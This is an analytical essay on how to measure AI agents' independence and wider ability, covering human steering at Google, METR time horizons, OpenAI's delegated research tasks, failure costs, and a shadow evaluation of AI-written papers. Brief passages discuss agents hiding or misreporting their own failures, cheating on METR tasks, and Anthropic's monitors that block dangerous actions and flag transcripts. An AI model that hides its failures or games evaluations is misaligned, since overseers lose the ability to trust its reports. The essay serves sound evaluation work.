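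Anthropic's chart also marks a "practical ceiling", the result for an ideal answer written by a model that was given the whole session. A model given only the earlier work can't be expected to reach that ceiling.

An agent working alone also has to notice when it has taken a detour. In the original sessions, the researcher or Claude realized something was wrong and got the work back on track. The study starts before that point and stops after one suggestion, so it doesn't test whether a model would have recovered by itself.

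### Google's figure on human steering

Google DeepMind has measured human involvement in finished work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released that October, concludes that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end, and that humans remained involved. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

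Both facts can be true because the first is about who typed the code and the second about who influenced the change. Suppose an agent writes 480 lines of a 500-line change, but halfway through, an engineer points out that it is editing the wrong service. AI wrote 96% of the code, but the change would have failed without the engineer.

The 88% figure probably excludes routine code review. Human developers across Google review AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, so the figure would presumably be close to 100% if review counted as steering. A human may therefore also have reviewed the other 12% of changes, even though they are counted as having no steering.

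The amount of help behind the 88% is also unclear. "Steer or contribute" could cover anything from a one-line hint to writing half the code. Some engineers may have stepped in out of habit when the agent would have managed without them, so the true need for steering may be lower. But if the remaining 12% were mostly small updates, agents would have done much less than 12% of the difficult work alone. A separate figure for troubleshooting, broken down by how long each fault would take a person to fix, would be more informative.

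The figure may already be out of date. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI systems that help build their successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents there now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. Those agents choose some of their own work, which Claude did not do in the training-job crash. But the lab hasn't disclosed how much of its computing they control, so the change could be anything from a small trial to a new way of working.

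Google's 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 76%. An engineer can steer heavily at the start of a session by writing a detailed plan, which Claude can then carry out without correction. Anthropic would count this as a success, while Google would presumably count the resulting change as human-steered.

### The same success rate with and without supervision

Imagine two teams that each give an agent 100 crashes. In both teams, 76 sessions succeed without a correction.

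| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | A page of background and likely causes | The error message |
| Approvals and answers from the engineer, per session | 15 | None |
| Longest time unattended | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
| Failures the agent reported itself | 4 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Both teams could report a success rate of 76%, but Team A's engineers are doing much of the troubleshooting themselves, and the rate might fall sharply if they stopped. Team B's engineers leave almost everything to the agent after the first message.

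**Interventions per session** is the easiest of these measures to collect. Anthropic reported that the average among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025. An average like this can fall because people split their work into shorter sessions, so interventions per 100 commands would be a better measure. Evaluators should also count each type of intervention separately, because approving a command, answering a question, suggesting a cause and taking over the keyboard give the agent very different amounts of help.

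The number of actions an agent takes between human messages is a related measure. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and analyzed data on how staff used Claude Code. Claude was taking about 20 actions in a row without human input, twice as many as six months earlier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). People were therefore interrupting less often, but 20 quick commands might take only two minutes, and the engineer might have watched all of them.

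**Time unattended** is harder to measure because an engineer who sends no messages may still be watching. A company could look for other signs of activity, such as scrolling through the agent's output or opening a file it had changed, and count only the time between these actions as unattended. For the training-job crash, this could distinguish two hours of independent work from two hours of work that an engineer was watching.

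OpenAI's figures on total use suggest that close supervision is becoming impossible. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who watched them for a full eight hours could spend only about ten and a half minutes on each hour of agent work. Much of that work must have gone unwatched, though running time doesn't measure its quality.

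OpenAI has also combined success and independence in one measure, the share of delegated research tasks that agents finish without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, this rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This measure is more informative about autonomy than a plain success rate because it doesn't count successes where someone helped during the task, though it still counts those that began with a very detailed request. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

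**How many of its own failures the agent reports** matters most for deciding whether to let it work unsupervised. Team B's agent reported 20 of its 24 failures, so it presented 80 crashes as fixed and was wrong about four of them, or 5%. Team A's agent reported only four of its 24, so it presented 96 as fixed and was wrong about 20, or 21%. Team A's engineers need to keep watching their agent, while Team B's can spend most of their time on the 20 crashes their agent reported as unfixed.

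An agent could get a perfect score on this measure by reporting doubts about everything, so a company would also have to count how often it doubted a fix that worked. To find the failures the agent didn't report, someone has to check a sample of the apparent successes weeks later. That takes a lot of work, but this is the only one of these measures that helps a company judge who would have caught a failure.

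Anthropic uses automatic monitors for part of this job. One checks agents' actions before they take effect and blocks dangerous ones. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家. Another reviews agents' work afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers.

Those numbers are useful for judging supervision against dangerous behavior, but much less useful for judging it against honest mistakes. An agent that blames the wrong network switch and recommends replacing it has done nothing dangerous, so a monitor that looks for forbidden actions would let this pass. The company would still rely on an engineer to notice that the network was slow.

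### Supplying only a goal

One could object that this standard is too strict. Human engineers rarely find their own problems, choose their own priorities and check their own work. A manager assigns them an outage, a colleague gives them access, and somebody else reviews the repair. Few people would deny that an engineer who solved the outage had worked independently.

Anthropic's staff usually need some experience before they are given a goal without a method, so an engineer who gives Claude a live incident with almost no instructions is treating it like an experienced colleague. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, which is a smaller responsibility than finding the cause of an unexplained crash.

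Anthropic also argues that AI progress could speed up greatly even if people still choose the goals. In its view, most of this progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If people spend only a small part of their time setting goals and agents do the rest, each person can direct much more work. Claude would take over the troubleshooting in this cycle.

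This objection is mostly right. Choosing the method is most of the work in a case like the training-job crash, so it would be unreasonable to say that Claude was merely following instructions because an engineer chose the problem. Who noticed the crash and who decided to work on it matter when judging whether AI can run a research program by itself, but much less when judging whether it can troubleshoot.

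The comparison with an experienced engineer works less well for the last two questions in the table. A manager can leave such an engineer alone with an outage partly because the engineer will say when a fix is uncertain and will come back if the fault returns. The manager has usually learned this from years of working together. An agent with the same success rate as the engineer would need much closer supervision if it hid its failures.

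For the training-job crash, Anthropic could largely settle how much the agent did on its own by publishing the engineer's opening message, the number of messages that followed, and whether anyone checked the fix before it reached the other jobs.

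## What success says about wider ability

A success rate measures performance only on the tasks tested. Most readers want to know something broader, such as how much human work an agent can replace, or whether an agent that fixes crashes could also do research. Companies often answer the first question by comparing the agent's time with a person's, as Anthropic does for the crashing training jobs.

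### Two hours instead of two to three days

Anthropic doesn't say who estimated that Claude's two hours of work on the crash would normally take two to three days, or how they made the estimate. Nobody solved the same crash without Claude, so the longer time can't have been measured.

It is also unclear whether the two to three days are working days or calendar days. Claude would be 8 to 12 times faster if they are working days (16 to 24 hours), and 24 to 36 times faster if they are calendar days (48 to 72 hours).

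The estimate also depends on how well the imagined engineer knew the system. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that, in a comparison METR ran, the engineers who maintained METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on problems in that code. If Anthropic's estimate is for a skilled newcomer, someone who knew the cluster well might have needed between one and five hours. But the estimate may have come from such a person, in which case no adjustment is needed.

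One chosen success can't show the average speedup, either. Suppose every open-ended problem takes an engineer 20 hours, the agent always works for two hours, and the engineer starts from scratch when it fails. With a 76% success rate, the average time to a solution is 2 + 0.24 × 20 = 6.8 hours. That is about three times faster than the engineer working alone, although the successful sessions are ten times faster. An hour of checking per session would reduce the average speedup to about 2.6 times.

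In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams about time savings more generally. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It warns that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

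That finding comes from a 2025 experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The misjudgment is more relevant, because people still can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

METR similarly criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger poll reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

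Time saved may not be the right measure. In its survey of AI users, METR distinguishes speed (the difference in how long a task takes) from value (what a person, their team or their managers would find valuable). Fixing the training-job crash two days early might save one engineer 20 hours of work, but it could also save days of computing on a very large cluster, so the fix could be worth much more than the engineer's time.

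### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses measured human times where it can. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter and equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

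For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.6. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how often it has to succeed.

A 12-hour horizon means that the model can replace 12 hours of human labor half the time, not that it can work alone for 12 hours (METR, 2026). Models usually finish much sooner. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

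The estimates for strong models are very imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, says this is because the test has few very long tasks and METR often has to guess how long those would take a person.

METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its collection and refitting the curve. Suppose the collection has only six tasks longer than 16 hours and the model solves three. In some draws, most of the long tasks will be ones the model solved, and the curve will then stay above 50% far beyond 16 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the same point about Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest problems, so there were few failures to show where its ability ended.

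Time horizons became harder to measure with later models. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it counted cheating. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

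The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

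Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

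### Messy work

Witkin argues that the measure should be abandoned. His best evidence is METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake.

The training-job crash differed in most of these ways. Other people were using the cluster, the set of failing jobs may have been changing, and a careless restart could have destroyed someone's work. METR also rated its longer tasks for "messiness", and no model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now very old, so the 30% figure is more useful as a warning about the test than as an estimate of what agents can do today.

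Witkin also objects to METR's human completion times. METR found many of its testers through its employees' professional contacts, paid them by the hour, and had only about three successful attempts per task. METR mainly replies that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that can do days or weeks of software work within a decade. Witkin answers that the errors may vary with task length. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster, real progress has been slower than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler's results mostly support METR here, but they can't rule out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

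*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, and that METR had published descriptions of its tasks. A company could train its model on similar problems and raise the model's horizon without making it more useful in general. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR underestimated the best agents because it did not run them in Claude Code or Codex. This criticism seems weaker, since METR tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference.

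Comparing the test with real work is the best way to see how much messiness matters. In OpenAI's October data, agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of these two ranges gives the second row below.

| Tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes |
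| OpenAI's delegated research, October 2026 | About 2 hours | About 16 minutes |

The second row is rough because it rests on two data points, but the gap is large, and OpenAI's researchers presumably had newer models than Opus 4.6. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports an even larger gap. He estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on METR's scale in September. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's real work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there.

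Part of this gap comes from the scoring. OpenAI's figure counts a task as unfinished if a researcher steps in, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. Researchers may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible. And METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours; Naam derived it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The factor of 133 therefore probably overstates how much messiness reduces ability. Still, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on far fewer than half of all 12-hour assignments at work.

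The gap also affects OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern. OpenAI says the intern's well-defined tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can be true even though OpenAI's agents, working alone, fail to finish most delegated tasks of four to eight hours.

### From fixing crashes to doing research

Skill at troubleshooting may not carry over even to other engineering work. Udinmwen reports that the OpenAI agents that succeed at 79% of training-run checks fail about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. An evaluator who saw only the 79% figure would greatly overestimate the agents' success on the inference tasks.

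Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a much bigger jump, from engineering to research. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent tackles the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't find or remember the answer.

They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments.

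The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the first a 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the second a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents did all of the engineering except for repairing a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved every other technical problem on their own, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

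The agents had trouble judging what their experiments showed. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which one of the paper's authors called "a huge leap". An engineer makes the same mistake by declaring an intermittent crash fixed after two clean runs. The crash will probably come back and reveal the mistake, but a weak experiment that finds nothing can be mistaken for a real negative result.

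AI reviewers also gave the agents a lot of criticism, much of which matched the human experts' later comments. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The study's two AI-written papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced their work. They published the reviews and invited collaborators who disagreed with them.

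The harness is a less convincing explanation for the failures, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all of them again. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better. The study also didn't test a person with only six days to work. The original authors worked for months, so the rejections don't show that a human would have done better than the agents in the same time. But the agents gave up on their best ideas within hours, so a longer deadline might not have helped them much.

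Agents have done far better on research with a clear score. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

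The contrast suggests that agents carry over from troubleshooting the ability to keep trying things when a clear signal shows whether each attempt helped. That signal can be a crash that stops happening or a numerical score that goes up. The two unpublished papers had no such signal, so the agents had to judge for themselves when they had learned enough.

Anthropic could reply that this matters less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from repeated scaling and fixing. How much less depends on the share of research that agents can speed up. If that share is *p* and agents make it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. With *s* = 100:

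| Share of the work that agents speed up | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 16.8 times |

Anthropic suggests that setting the direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which would put its research near the bottom row. Kapoor and Narayanan think there may be many bottlenecks, and they don't expect progress on narrow, checkable tasks to produce explosive growth. Their study supports them on one point, since deciding whether an experiment has settled a question happens throughout a project. It would therefore be wrong to count everything after the choice of topic as work that agents already do well. Neither side has measured how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

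### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic looked for the overall effect. METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Put another way, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two, according to METR, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

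METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace at which Anthropic improved its models doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times what it was before.

Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. Open-ended troubleshooting is usually messy. A doubled pace of improvement also does not mean a doubled success rate, since a model that already solves 76% of its tasks can gain at most 24 percentage points.

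The cause of the acceleration is better evidence about messy work. Anthropic's researchers spend much of their time on failed runs, confusing results and broken systems. If AI help produced most of the acceleration, agents must be useful for at least some of this work, because otherwise it would have remained a bottleneck. However, people were directing the agents, and METR understood that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. So the assessment is evidence that Claude is a valuable troubleshooter when it works with engineers, but much weaker evidence of how it would do without them.

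Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this reasoning, and METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low but, unlike the company, considers it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

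### What a failure costs

Whether 76% is a good success rate depends on what happens when the agent fails. The table shows the average hours gained or lost per task at two success rates, assuming each success saves an engineer 18 hours.

| Cost of each failure | 76% success | 98% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 13 gained | 18 gained |
| 100 hours | 10 lost | 16 gained |
| 1,000 hours | 226 lost | 2 lost |

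The first row could be a wrong guess about a setting on a test machine, which someone notices and reverses the same morning. The second could be a bad repair that corrupts a week of results. In the third, the agent could damage a large training run that many people depend on. Delegation breaks even when a failure loses 57 hours at a 76% success rate, or 882 hours at 98%.

METR similarly notes, in discussing time horizons, that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect. The curve for Opus 4.6 would put its 98% horizon at about one minute. METR didn't design the curve for such high reliability, so that number is almost meaningless, but it shows how little we can infer from a 50% horizon about work where failures are serious.

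A small test also cannot establish high reliability. Even if GPT-6 Astra had solved all 41 of OpenAI's bugs, its true success rate could still have been 93%, because a model with that rate would solve all 41 about one time in 20. By the same one-in-20 standard, ruling out a rate below 98% would take 149 successes in a row, and ruling out one below 99% would take 299. METR likewise estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in the tasks.

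Failures can also take more human work to sort out as agents improve. METR warns that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. Raising the success rate from 76% to 88% halves the number of failures, but if the average failure then takes twice as much work to sort out, the total work stays the same.

Companies can often reduce the time lost to a mistake more easily than they can raise the success rate. If engineers make the agent test its repair on a copy of the system and keep a way to undo it, a mistake that would have wasted 100 hours might waste only two. In the example above, that turns an average loss of 10 hours into an average gain of 13, with no change to the agent or its 76% success rate.
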